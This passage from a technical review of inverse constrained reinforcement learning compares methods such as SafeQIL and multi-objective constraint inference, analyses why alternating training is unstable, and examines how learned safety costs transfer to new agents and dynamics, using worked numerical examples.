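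A second device limits optimism about unfamiliar states. For each one, the learner finds the most similar demonstrated state and discourages any Q-value above the value of what the expert did there. Suppose d = 0.2, an action's reward is 2, the discounted value of what follows is 10, and the similar demonstrated state has a value of 8. The ordinary estimate would be 12. Mixing in the penalty lowers it to 9.1, and the limit lowers it further to 8.6. This is still above 8 because the limit is soft, and a high enough reward can outweigh it.

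Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks, with 40 demonstrations per task that people recorded by steering with a keyboard. The table gives the average reward over three seeds, with the average safety cost per episode in brackets.

| Task | SafeQIL | Variational ICRL | Pure imitation (GAIL) | No constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 5.3 (34) | 21.9 (63) | 7.2 (45) | 27.5 (49) | 11.4 (0) |
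| Drive in a circle | 27.1 (29) | 26.3 (5) | 11.9 (34) | 58.8 (392) | 24.3 (0) |
| Press buttons | −3.8 (70) | −14.1 (35) | 0.1 (98) | 19.5 (299) | 14.1 (0) |
| Push a box | −0.6 (57) | −9.1 (56) | 0.8 (88) | 1.5 (245) | 7.5 (0) |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30 to 93 per cent compared with the unconstrained agent. It also had a lower average cost than maximum-likelihood ICRL on every task, under both settings tested for that method. Variational ICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, but on two of those it earned far less reward.

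None of the methods comes near the human drivers, who never incurred a cost. On the last two tasks, SafeQIL's reward was negative, so it avoided some of the danger without learning the tasks. On the button task, the standard deviation of its cost was 73, larger than the average.

The ablations don't show that the limit on Q-values makes the agent safer. Without it, the average cost on the goal task was 29, lower than the full method's 34. Papadopoulos and Vouros point to the larger variation between seeds without the limit, a standard deviation of 14 compared with 3 for the full method, but three seeds are too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

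SafeQIL learns no cost function, so it also has nothing that a different agent could reuse except the classifier, which only recognises states like those in the demonstrations. Its Q-values depend on the reward and the dynamics, so they are tied to the training task even more closely than a reward correction is.

### One rule, several preferences

By contrast, multi-objective constraint inference, the method of Shah and colleagues, learns both a reward and a constraint instead of folding the constraint into the reward. The demonstrations come from several types of expert who want different things but obey the same hard constraints, and the trajectories are not labelled by type. Each type has its own weights on a shared list of features, which can express a preference for grass or for rocks, for example.

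The method repeats the following steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each trajectory came from each type, given the current weights and constraints.
2. Update each type's weights by maximum-entropy IRL, counting each trajectory in proportion to that probability.
3. Run Scobee and Sastry's greedy search for forbidden states, using the likelihood of all the trajectories together.

Because of the greedy search, the method needs a finite table of states and doesn't yet apply to the continuous robots.

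On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error of the learned constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a greedy maximum-likelihood search and 0.36 for neural ICRL. If every cell is either forbidden or free, an error of 0.027 means less than one wrong cell out of 25, and 0.25 means about six. The method took a little over twice as long as the greedy search and about a thirteenth as long as neural ICRL.

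The separate types contribute little to this result. When Shah and colleagues forced the method to explain all the trajectories with a single type, the error averaged 0.027 over 50 runs, against 0.023 with two types, and the standard deviations were above 0.03. Even with one type, the method was far more accurate than the baselines. It probably does better because it learns the reward, while the baselines are given a reward that can't fit both kinds of expert.

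Learning the reward makes it ambiguous whether experts avoid a state because of the reward or because of a constraint, which is why ICRL holds the reward fixed. In the test grids, the forbidden cells were exactly the water cells, and water was also one of the features. The method learned both negative weights for water and bans on it, so the learned reward explained part of the experts' avoidance. A harder test would forbid some cells that look the same as allowed ones, so that a preference over terrain could not explain why the experts avoid them.

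The method also marked some ordinary cells as forbidden because no expert had visited them, and these errors became slightly more common on larger grids with the same 20 demonstrations. The user has to specify the number of types in advance.

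## Why alternating training is unstable

In alternating training, the right policy depends on the current cost function and the right cost function depends on the current policy, so updating one can undo some of the progress made on the other. Papers that propose a new ICRL method often cite this instability as a motivation, but few measure its causes.

### A cycle among three routes

In a constructed example, routes A, B and E have returns of 10, 9 and 8. A and B are forbidden, so the expert takes E. The policy always takes the best route that the network allows, and the constraint step uses only the latest policy's trips.

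| Round | Route the network forbids | Route the policy takes | Effect of the constraint step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A | Forbids A |
| 2 | A | B | Forbids B, forgets A |
| 3 | B | A | Forbids A, forgets B |
| 4 | A | B | Forbids B, forgets A |

A neural network uses the same weights for every route, so the update that forbids B while keeping E allowed can also raise φ on A. The round 2 data contain no trips along A that could correct this. A table with a separate cost for each route would keep what was learned about A.

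If the constraint step in round 2 also uses the trips from round 1, it has to distinguish E from both A and B, so it forbids both, and the policy takes E in round 3. Gaurav and colleagues found that training on one grid diverged or cycled without stored policies, but they note that the collection of stored policies can become very large before training converges. Kim and colleagues' regret argument also relies on past policies.

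Liu and colleagues illustrate ICRL with a grid on which every region forbidden in one round stays forbidden in the next. The greedy search also keeps earlier regions forbidden, but a neural network needs data from earlier rounds to do so.

Randomness in the policy also helps. With an entropy weight of 1, the policy in round 1 would take A on 67 per cent of trips, B on 24 per cent and E on 9 per cent. The constraint step would then have samples of both forbidden routes at once and lower φ on both.

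The method of Anwar and colleagues samples trajectories only from the current policy, and they list its entropy weight as 0.0, so it seems vulnerable to such cycles. It still reached expert level, possibly because the robots' forbidden states all lay beyond a single line, so lowering φ on some of them would tend to lower it on the rest.

### Policies and values that lag behind the cost

The constraint step assumes that the forward step has found the best policy under the current cost. In practice, training stops after a fixed number of steps, and the policy may still be poor. A half-trained robot might fall over in places where the expert never falls. The constraint step would then raise the cost of lying on the ground, even though no rule forbids it and the robot fell only because it was poorly trained.

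The evidence for this problem is indirect. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in some of the easier environments, agents with learned constraints outperformed an agent trained on the true constraint. The most likely explanation is that the agent given the true constraint was not trained well enough. Gaurav and colleagues gave the same explanation for their poor half-cheetah results.

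Training every policy to convergence would be slow. In the benchmark, a single seed already took 2 to 4 hours on the robot tasks and 10 to 12 hours on the motorway tasks.

Even a well-trained policy can depend on outdated estimates. PPO uses a critic to estimate future reward, and Anwar and colleagues trained a second one to estimate future cost. After a constraint step, the second critic still predicts costs under the old cost function. Suppose a region that used to be free now costs 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, staying there forever has a discounted cost of 100. If each critic update closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the estimate is only about 65 after ten updates, so the agent is penalized too little for staying.

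Baert and colleagues prove that their forward step converges to the best policy if the number of actions is finite and the cost stays fixed while it runs. The proof doesn't apply if the cost changes before the forward step has finished.

Hugessen and colleagues used separate critics and resets to reduce this lag, with little effect. Stale values are a plausible cause of instability, but this experiment gives little reason to think they are the main one.

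### A multiplier that lags or overshoots

After each round of policy training, the Lagrange multiplier λ changes by a learning rate times the policy's cost minus the budget. In the two-path problem, the short path returns 2 more than the long one. If the short path has a cost of 1 and the policy has no entropy term, the policy takes the short path until λ exceeds 2.

With a budget of 0.01, a starting value of λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each update adds 0.099 to λ while the policy takes the short path, so λ passes 2 after 11 updates. The policy then switches to the long path, and λ falls by 0.001 per update. After about 90 updates, λ drops below 2 and the policy goes back to the short path for one update. From then on, the policy takes the short path on about one update in a hundred, which matches the budget on average.

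The constraint step uses the current policy, which takes the short path either always or never, instead of this average. If the constraint step then halves the short path's cost, λ has to rise from 2 to 4 before the policy avoids the path again.

A higher learning rate for λ shortens the lag but increases the overshoot. Anwar and colleagues started λ at 1 with a learning rate of 0.1 for the half-cheetah, and at 0.1 with a learning rate of 1 for the ant. With the ant's settings, λ would pass 2 after two updates in the two-path problem, but a single update could overshoot by almost 1. The cost is never negative, so if their listed budget of 0.0 is exact, λ can never fall and any overshoot is permanent.

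The benchmark paper describes Lagrangian methods as sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate, and attributes large variation in training and poor convergence to this sensitivity. It presents this as a known limitation and reports no experiment that varies the two settings.

Their results allow a rough check because the GAIL-style method is the only one without a multiplier. The table gives the standard deviation of each method's feasible reward as a percentage of its mean.

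| Task | GAIL-style (no multiplier) | Classifier | Maximum likelihood | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 12% | 57% | 45% | 13% |
| Ant | 14% | 17% | 15% | 18% |
| Pendulum | 2% | 98% | 160% | 67% |
| Walker | 3% | 9% | 41% | 101% |
| Swimmer | 26% | 107% | 170% | 81% |

The GAIL-style method has the smallest relative spread on all five robots. But on the pendulum it was consistent only because it broke the constraint in every run, and the other methods' relative spreads are inflated where their mean reward is close to zero. The methods also differ in ways other than the multiplier. Hugessen and colleagues also removed the multiplier, but variation between seeds was still their method's main weakness. The multiplier may well contribute to the instability, but removing it isn't enough to make training stable.

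### Alternatives to the multiplier

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) enforces the constraint within each policy update by searching for the best new policy that is within a small distance of the old one and meets the cost limit. The benchmark's researchers considered replacing the multiplier with CPO but warn that it needs more computation, so ICRL might not finish training in a reasonable time. They give no timings for CPO. The concern is reasonable, because ICRL has to solve the forward step again after every change to the cost function, and would repeat the extra computation each time.

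Gaurav and colleagues use a forward step that takes less computation. It first changes the policy to lower its cost until it is within the budget, then takes some steps that only raise the reward, and repeats the two phases. Nothing accumulates from one update to the next, so no multiplier can lag behind. However, the reward steps can take the policy over the budget again, and the method doesn't guarantee that the final policy is within it.

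They preferred this to a multiplier because Lagrangian methods tend to oscillate. But they measured that oscillation only in the constraint step, so a multiplier might not have oscillated in the forward step.

### A network that is too sure

The output φ usually comes from a sigmoid, which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. The derivative of log φ with respect to z is 1 − φ, so it almost vanishes when φ is close to 1. If the network wrongly allows something with φ close to 1, training corrects the mistake slowly.

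In the two-path problem with φ = 0.5 on the short path, the policy takes that path 79 per cent of the time, and the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to z is −0.787 × 0.5 ≈ −0.39. With φ = 0.999, the policy takes it 88 per cent of the time, but the derivative is only −0.0009, so the network learns about 450 times more slowly even though its error is larger.

A confident ban on a harmless path can also persist. Once φ is near 0 there, the policy stops taking the path. If the expert doesn't take it either, the data contain no examples of it that could correct the ban. The sparsity penalty is supposed to pull φ back up, but its derivative with respect to z contains the factor φ(1 − φ), which is about 0.001 at φ = 0.001, so the penalty has little effect. If the expert does use the path, φ recovers quickly because the derivative of log φ with respect to z is close to 1.

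The closest measurement of the effect of a saturating cost output comes from Hugessen and colleagues, who got most of their improvement by replacing a clipped output with a penalised one. Clipping saturates more harshly than a sigmoid, but the result shows that the shape of the output can matter a good deal.

### Reweighting old trajectories

When Anwar and colleagues update φ several times per forward step, the later updates use trajectories from a policy trained on an older φ. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving more weight to trajectories that are more likely under the new φ and less weight to the others.

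Write φ_old for the network when the policy was trained and φ_new for the current one. Under the maximum-entropy model, the ratio of a trajectory's new probability to its old one is

P_new(τ) / P_old(τ) = [φ_new(τ) / φ_old(τ)] × [Z_old / Z_new].

The reward cancels because it is the same in both. Anwar and colleagues assume that the normalising constants Z_old and Z_new are nearly equal and drop the second factor. They also apply the weight to single steps instead of whole trajectories:

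ω(s,a) = φ_new(s,a) / φ_old(s,a).

In the gradient, each step of the policy's trajectories then counts ω times, while the expert's steps keep a weight of 1.

Single-step weights avoid the extreme values that whole-trajectory weights can take. If φ falls by 1 per cent at every step of a 1,000-step trajectory, the whole trajectory's weight is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.00004. If φ rises by 1 per cent at every step, the weight is about 21,000. With weights this uneven, one or two trajectories would dominate the average.

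But the move from trajectories to single steps is an approximation. The derivation replaces the average of a product with a product of averages, as though the steps of a trajectory were independent. If φ fell sharply on the first step of the lower bridge, the new policy would rarely get onto the bridge, but the later steps of the old crossings would still count in full.

Assuming that Z is unchanged can also cause a large error. Suppose one update lowers φ on the short path from 0.5 to 0.25, giving that path a weight of 0.5. The old policy took it 78.7 per cent of the time, so its reweighted share is 39 per cent. The correct share under the new φ is 65 per cent, because Z_new is only 0.61 times Z_old. The long path keeps a weight of 1, so its share stays at 21 per cent when it should rise to 35.

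In this example, dividing by the average weight, 0.61, would give exactly the right shares. This standard correction needs no extra data. But no reweighting can help with routes that the old policy never took. In the three-route example, trips along A contain no information about B.

### Stopping the constraint step early

Anwar and colleagues justify the assumption about Z with their second safeguard, which ends the constraint step if φ has changed too much. They measure the change by the KL divergence between the old and new policies in both directions. The forward divergence, KL(old‖new), is large if the new policy would rarely take actions that the old one often took. The reverse divergence, KL(new‖old), is large if the new policy would often take actions that the old one rarely took, which is when the old data are least useful.

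They bound both divergences with the weights of whole trajectories. Let ω(τ) be the product of the single-step weights along a trajectory, and let ω̄ be its average over the old policy's trajectories. The bounds are

KL(old‖new) ≤ 2 log ω̄,

KL(new‖old) ≤ average of [(ω(τ) − ω̄) log ω(τ)] / ω̄.

After each update of φ, the learner computes both numbers. If the first reaches 10 or the second reaches 2.5, it ends the constraint step and trains a new policy.

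In the example, where φ on the short path falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the reverse divergence is 0.050 and its bound is 0.096. The forward divergence is 0.045, but the formula for its bound gives 2 log 0.61 ≈ −1.0, which can't be an upper bound because the divergence is never negative. The cause seems to be a slip in the appendix, which inverts the ratio to φ_old/φ_new when deriving the forward bound. With that ratio, the formula gives 1.16, which is a valid but loose bound here. The learner can avoid using a bound by computing the forward divergence exactly, as log ω̄ minus the average of log ω(τ).

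If the code follows the printed formula, the forward test can't end a constraint step in which φ only falls, because ω̄ is then at most 1 and its logarithm at most 0. Stopping the step would therefore depend on the reverse test whenever the network is mainly adding constraints.

The thresholds are also loose for a small problem. In the two-path problem, the reverse bound doesn't reach 2.5 until φ on the short path has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.014. By then the policy's correct share of short trips is 9 per cent, but reweighting the old data gives 2 per cent. Z has also fallen to less than a quarter of its old value. Because the weights multiply, long episodes can reach the limit after much smaller changes per step, so the rule is probably stricter on the robots.

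### The half-cheetah ablation

To test the two safeguards, Anwar and colleagues trained the half-cheetah with both, with each alone and with neither. In each case they varied the maximum number of constraint updates per forward step and averaged results over 5 seeds. They compared reward and violations with the best values the full method had reached in the main experiment, and concluded that both safeguards were important to the method's success.

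This ablation is the most direct test of a single source of instability in alternating ICRL, since it switches the safeguards on and off and keeps the other settings fixed. It covers only one robot, with a single threshold as the constraint. The results appear as learning curves, and the text doesn't quantify the effect. The ablation supports using the safeguards when the constraint step reuses data, but it doesn't test the approximations behind the weights, since no version used the exact correction.

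Training a new policy after every update of φ would make both safeguards unnecessary, but it would require up to ten times as many forward steps.

### What the convergence proofs cover

The guarantees of Gaurav et al., Kim et al. and Baert et al. all require a forward step that finds the best policy. Liu and Zhu analyze an unfinished inner loop in more detail in *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems* (2022). In their setting, the reward is also unknown, and several learners each hold some of the demonstrations and exchange estimates without sharing the demonstrations themselves. An outer loop adjusts the cost, and for each cost an inner loop takes K steps to estimate the reward and the multiplier.

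They prove that the learners come to agree on a cost, and that its distance from a stationary point is eventually at most a constant divided by √(log K). A stationary point is one where no small change improves the likelihood to first order. The remaining error depends on K, so a longer outer loop can't remove it. To halve the bound, K must be raised to the fourth power, for example from 100 steps to 100 million. This is an upper limit, so actual training may converge much faster.

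The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The reward and the cost are weighted sums of features chosen in advance. This makes the inner problem strictly convex, so that it has a single best answer.
- The constraint is hard, and the learners know the transition probabilities.
- The step sizes shrink at prescribed rates.
- The learners can communicate often enough, and in the outer loop each one hears from all the others.

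A deep cost network violates the first assumption because its output isn't a weighted sum of fixed features. A simulator alone doesn't provide the transition probabilities, though a learner can estimate averages from trial runs. The algorithm also uses the exact optimal policy for each set of weights, which PPO doesn't provide. The theorem therefore covers unfinished estimates of the reward and the multiplier, but not a half-trained policy, which is the more common problem in deep ICRL.

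In a later paper from the same group, *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also stop their inner loop early and prove convergence at a faster rate of 1/√K, so four times as many iterations halve the bound. Here K counts the outer iterations, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Their learner infers another agent's reward while interacting with it and learns no constraint, so the result only suggests what might be provable for ICRL.

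*Learning Multi-Agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* (Liu and Zhu, 2023) covers demonstrations that arrive one after another. It bounds the total constraint violation over N rounds by a constant multiple of N^η₂, where η₂ is between 1/2 and 1. If η₂ = 0.6, running 100 times as many rounds multiplies the bound on the total by about 16, so the bound on the average per round falls to about a sixth. The average regret also falls towards zero.

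The fourth guarantee concerns learning from few demonstrations. In *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Zhu (2024) first learn typical rewards and constraints from related tasks, then adapt them to a new task. They prove that the first stage gets within ε of a stationary point after a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε². Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes up to a hundred times as many iterations.

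The learned constraint can be wrong even when training is close to a stationary point. In the two-path problem, a network with φ = 0.999 on the forbidden path has a derivative of only −0.0009, so it would pass a test with ε = 0.001 while still allowing that path.

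## How well learned costs transfer to new agents, tasks and dynamics

A wrong constraint can go unnoticed as long as the agent stays in its training task, because many cost functions lead to the same policy there. Reusing the cost is a harder test, and what it requires depends on what has changed:

- With a new reward, the agent may have reasons to go where neither the expert nor the old policy went. The cost has to be right there too, and it mustn't contain leftovers of the old task.
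- A new body may have different joints and sensors. The cost can then depend only on quantities that both bodies have, such as position.
- With new dynamics, the same action in the same state leads somewhere else. The cost has to mark what is forbidden, and not the behaviour that used to lead there.

These changes often occur together, since a robot with a new body nearly always moves differently. Yue and colleagues' guarantee for hard constraints covers only state-action pairs that were forbidden and tempting in both environments, so much of the question of transfer has to be answered by experiment.

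### From an ant to a point

Anwar and colleagues took the constraint learned from the Ant, which must not go below x = −3, and applied it to two new agents. The first was a simple Point robot that earns reward for moving anticlockwise around a circle of radius 10. About 40 per cent of that circle lies beyond the limit, so the robot can't complete a lap without violating the constraint. The second was the Ant with two of its four legs disabled. For both agents, they kept φ fixed and ran only the forward step, with 5 seeds.

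Only the agents with the ICRL constraint reached expert-level reward. Agents with the constraint from the GAIL-style method or the binary classifier had no violations, but they earned less than the nominal agent, which ignores the constraint. The nominal agent's reward should be very easy to beat, because test episodes end at the first violation and this limits how much it can earn. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the constraints from the two baselines were too restrictive.

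This result separates ICRL from the GAIL-style method, which had tied with it in the original tasks. Part of the difference may come from how the test uses the GAIL-style output. During training, that method's policy maximised r + log φ. If φ is 0.5 everywhere, the reward at every step falls by the same 0.69, which doesn't change the best policy in episodes of fixed length. The transfer test instead uses the cost 1 − φ with a budget near zero. A cost of 0.5 per step exceeds that budget whatever the agent does, so λ keeps rising until even small differences in φ outweigh the reward, which can make the discriminator useless as a constraint.

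For the Point robot, Anwar and colleagues had to retrain the constraint network on the Ant's x and y coordinates alone, because the Point robot has no legs and the Ant's other inputs don't apply to it. They therefore chose what could transfer, and someone who knows that the rule concerns position already knows a good part of the rule the network is meant to learn.

The damaged Ant is the better test in this respect. It has the same inputs as the healthy Ant, so it didn't need a new network, and its limp probably produced joint angles that the expert never showed. A network that had learned the healthy Ant's gait instead of the rule could have classified the limp as a violation.

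### Separating the task from the rule

A learned cost can also contain part of the old task's goal. In the two-path problem, maximum likelihood assigned some cost to the harmless long path because one expert took it less often than the model predicted. If a new goal lay along that path, this cost would discourage the agent from taking it.

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, try to remove such leftovers. Their method doesn't need the task reward, only a class of functions to which it belongs. It learns a total reward r by IRL and splits it into two parts,

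r = r_p + r_c,

where r_p is the task reward and r_c the remainder. The learner chooses r_p from the permitted class so that a policy following r_p alone would behave as much as possible like the policy for r, as measured by the KL divergence between their actions. Suppose r falls with distance from the goal and also falls when a tray tilts. If the class contains only functions of distance, the first effect goes into r_p and the penalty for tilting remains in r_c.

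For a new task, Jang and colleagues use −r_c as the cost, add the task's reward and find a new multiplier λ. They set the cost limit to the highest cost of any step in the demonstrations. This is close to the conversion Hugessen and colleagues had in mind. The positive limit allows small leftover costs on harmless steps. The limit is meant to apply at every step, but the objective as printed has a single multiplier on the expected cost, so low-cost steps can offset high-cost ones.

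Jang and colleagues tested the method in three simulated tasks, with 32 demonstrations each:

- A tray had to carry an object to a goal without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The 6,000 test environments used three types of object, half of them with start and goal positions drawn at random.
- A point had to reach a goal while staying between 0.1 and 0.15 units from a wall. The tests used 100 new curved walls.
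- A bar had to wipe a curved surface while pressing on it with at least a given force, again on 100 new curves.

The method had the lowest violation rate in all the new environments. In the tray task, it reached the goal with the object upright in up to 89.1 per cent of attempts. With two objects that weren't in the demonstrations, its lead over the next best method, by Anwar and colleagues, reached 72 per cent. The earlier neural methods did much better with starts and goals like the demonstrated ones, but their success rates fell sharply when the object changed.

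Jang and colleagues also compared the learned constraint with the true task reward in 100 simple reaching environments. The correlation was near zero for their method and high for the baselines, which supports the explanation that the baselines' costs contained parts of the task.

Jang and colleagues also ran the method on a real robot arm. After learning from 16 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, the arm carried a T-shaped one without tilting it far. In a second test, it moved a ball along a new curved wall. These tests show that the approach can work on hardware, but the paper gives no success rates for them.

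The choice of inputs also helped here. The network for the wall task received the distance to the wall, so a new wall produced much the same inputs as the old one. If it had received map coordinates instead, the learned rule would have described the old wall's location. The user must also choose the class of task rewards, and any expert preference that the class can't express, such as the drivers' dislike of tolls, ends up in the constraint.

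### The point of no return

Even with cleaner separation, new dynamics make transfer difficult. A driver who never hits a tree also never gets into a position where hitting it is unavoidable. Qadri and colleagues distinguish the failure set, which contains the states where the car has hit the tree, from the backward reachable tube, which also contains every state from which the car can't be sure of avoiding the tree under the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind. They argue that demonstrations reveal the tube.

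They first prove that a ban on the failure set and a ban on the tube have the same best policies. Entering the tube leads to failure, and the failure set lies inside the tube, so a policy that avoids either one also avoids the other. Therefore, no number of safe demonstrations under the same dynamics can distinguish the two bans.

Their second result describes what an ideal learner finds after one round. The learner starts with no constraint and trains a policy with an entropy term, so this policy visits every state at least occasionally. The best classifier for separating its states from the expert's is

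c(s) = log(ρ_π(s) / ρ_E(s)),

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the frequencies with which the policy and the expert visit state s. Inside the tube ρ_E is zero, so the cost is infinite. Outside it, the expert's own entropy term makes ρ_E positive, so the cost is finite. The states with infinite cost are exactly the tube.

The proof requires an expert who visits every safe state, which Qadri and colleagues admit is hard to guarantee in practice. They point out that demonstrations of many tasks together come closer to covering every safe state.

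### Three cars and one stopping distance

Braking shows how a learned constraint depends on dynamics. A car travelling at speed v that can decelerate at a m/s² needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. With a = 5, that is v²/10 metres, or 40 metres at 20 m/s. An expert driving this car never gets closer to an obstacle than this stopping distance, so a perfectly learned constraint forbids getting any closer.

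A second car with a = 8 can stop in 25 metres. The learned limit is 15 metres too strict for this car and may rule out a route it could drive safely. If the car starts 30 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the constraint rules out its starting position, and the problem has no solution.

A third car has weaker brakes, with a = 4, and needs 50 metres to stop. If its controller treats 40 metres as a safe distance and starts braking there, the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

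The outcome is different if the third car trains a new policy in its own dynamics, with the learned limit as a hard constraint at every speed. If the car starts braking at 40 metres, it is 30.5 metres from the obstacle when it has slowed to 18 m/s, but the limit at that speed is 32.4 metres. Training would penalise this violation, so the car would learn to start braking at 50 metres. The constraint is then safe without being too strict. So the 40-metre limit is dangerous for the third car only when a controller checks it moment by moment without planning ahead.

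Qadri and colleagues analyse this retraining case and conclude that a constraint learned from a very agile system has no downside for a less agile one, while a constraint from a clumsy system makes an agile one too cautious or can leave it with no solution. Neither case leads to unsafe behaviour, because every tube contains the failure set.

They also expect excess caution when the constraint passes from a moderately agile system to a clumsy one, but their argument shows only that the combined ban is at least as large as the clumsy system's own tube. If the clumsy system can do nothing that the other can't, as with the third car, the ban equals that tube. The more agile system can't be sure of avoiding failure from inside its own tube, so the clumsy one can't either, and its tube already includes those states. Excess caution arises only when the systems have different strengths, such as when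 one brakes well and the other steers well.

These conclusions about transfer come from reasoning about sets, and Qadri and colleagues didn't test them by training a policy on one system with a constraint from another.

### What the experiments support

The experiments test the earlier claim that the learner recovers the tube. Qadri and colleagues ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task algorithm on two versions of a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. Both cars cruise at 0.6 units per second, and a disturbance can push them at up to 0.6 in each coordinate. The agile car can change its speed by up to 1.5 and the clumsy one by up to 0.7. When the agile car faces the obstacle, it can reverse at 0.9, which is fast enough to escape even if the disturbance pushes it diagonally. The clumsy car can reverse only at 0.1, so the disturbance can push it into the obstacle.

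Qadri and colleagues computed the true tubes numerically on a grid with 200 cells for each of the car's two coordinates and its heading. The clumsy car had a visibly larger tube, and the learned constraints resembled the two tubes. Most of this evidence comes from the plots, because the accuracy scores, according to their caption, use the failure set rather than the tube as the reference.

For the agile car, the tube is almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier work seemed to recover the true constraint because it mostly used agile systems. This probably applies to the Ant too. A walking robot can stop within a short distance of a line at x = −3, so disabling two legs hardly moves the point of no return. The successful transfer to the damaged Ant is therefore weak evidence that learned costs would transfer to heavy or fast machines.

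Learning the tube helps when the dynamics stay the same. An agent that knows only where the tree is has to learn by trial and error that braking late causes a crash. With the tube, it can reject such plans as soon as a crash becomes unavoidable, which should shorten the search for a policy. Qadri and colleagues compare the tube to a value function and the tree's location to a reward. A value function makes good actions easier to find, but it is specific to one system.

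### Two costs that agree until the dynamics change

The theory of learned rewards explains why the problem is so hard to solve. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse of ICRL, in which the learner knows the costs and infers the reward. Their results apply directly to reward corrections but only by analogy to costs.

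One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which moves reward from one time to another without changing which policy is best. The same can be done to a cost. Choose any number η(s) for each state and define

c′(s,a) = c(s,a) + γE[η(s′)] − η(s).

Over a run, the formula adds η(s′) at each step and subtracts it at the next, so only the term for the starting state remains. That term is the same for every policy, so c and c′ impose the same constraint once the budget is shifted by that amount.

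The tube fits this pattern. Suppose that a crash costs 1, that entering the tube always leads to a crash, and that there is no discounting. Let η be 1 inside the tube and 0 outside. Then c′ assigns a cost of 1 to entering the tube and 0 to the crash itself. For the original car, which starts outside the tube, every policy has the same total cost under c and c′. A car with better brakes can enter the old tube and still stop in time, for a total cost of 0 under c and 1 under c′.

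An active budget adds a second ambiguity. In one of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's examples, two actions have rewards of 0 and 2, and a constraint limits the second action to 75 per cent of the time. The expert's entropy weight is 1, so without the limit the expert would take the second action 88 per cent of the time. A learner that ignores the constraint infers a difference in reward of only 1.1, which would produce the 75 per cent rate without any limit. If someone later lifts the limit, this learner still predicts 75 per cent rather than 88.

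Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under technical conditions that an entropy term satisfies, a learned reward transfers to all slightly different dynamics and all budgets only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. Demonstrations under a single set of dynamics aren't enough to determine the reward this precisely if it can take any form and there is more than one state. This supports Yue and colleagues' finding that a reward correction may fail in a new environment.

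One solution is to restrict the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the learner can then recover the reward exactly if no combination of those features can reproduce potential shaping or the known costs. Anyone who knows the dynamics can check this condition with a matrix calculation.

Qadri and colleagues similarly suggest learning costs from features that don't depend on the dynamics. In the braking example, the network would receive the distance to the obstacle but not the speed. Some expert will have crept to within one metre of the obstacle, so the cost must allow that distance and forbid only contact. Anwar and colleagues did something similar when they reduced the Ant to its x and y coordinates. The risk is that the true rule may depend on a missing input, as a speed limit would if the network didn't receive the speed.

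### Demonstrations under several dynamics

Demonstrations under different dynamics can help when those under one set of dynamics leave the cost ambiguous. Qadri and colleagues propose learning a separate constraint for each system and taking the minimum of the resulting costs, so that a state is forbidden only if every system's constraint forbids it. They leave testing this to future work.

For the three cars, the minimum at 20 m/s would be 25 metres, set by the car with the best brakes, so the combined constraint still covers more than the obstacle itself. If the systems differ only in agility, the combined constraint is the same as the most agile system's, and the other demonstrations add nothing. But if one car brakes well and another swerves well, each would be safe in some states where the other would not, so both would help narrow the constraint.

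Taking the minimum also makes the combined constraint more likely to allow forbidden states. If each of three networks wrongly allows 5 per cent of these states, independently of the others, the combined constraint wrongly allows about 14 per cent. It also wrongly bans fewer permitted states, but that is a poor trade where a single violation is serious.

For rewards, there is more theory on how many environments a learner needs expert data from. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a reward learned from experts under two sufficiently different dynamics transfers to any other dynamics, while one learned from a single expert is guaranteed to transfer only when the dynamics change slightly.

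Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which dynamics to demonstrate in when each demonstration is expensive. A laboratory can cheaply change the friction of a surface or the mass of an object, for instance, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Their learner works in two phases:

1. It requests demonstrations in each available set of dynamics in turn until its estimate of the reward is reliable enough to guide the choice.
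2. It then requests each demonstration where the expert's behaviour would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

A set of dynamics is informative about part of the reward if changing that part would noticeably change how the expert behaves under those dynamics. Villin and colleagues prove that the largest loss of reward across the available dynamics shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of sets of dynamics. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward.

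The proof assumes finitely many states and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and it doesn't cover learned constraints. By the same principle, the car with the best brakes would be the best choice, because its driver can safely enter states that other drivers must avoid.

### A safety filter made from the tube

Yang and Sibai use the tube's dependence on dynamics. They take a reference controller that performs a task without regard for safety and add a filter that changes its actions only when necessary. The filter requires information about which states the system can still be kept safe from, and the tube provides it.

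The filter uses a control barrier function B(x), which is zero or positive in states x that count as safe. At each moment, the filter picks the action closest to the reference controller's for which

dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may fall while it is large, but at the boundary, where B = 0, it must not fall any further. If some action always satisfies the condition, the system stays in the safe set.

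Yang and Sibai represent B by a neural network, and a constraint learned from demonstrations provides its training labels. They repeat the following steps:

1. Simulate the reference controller and label each state as safe or unsafe with the current constraint.
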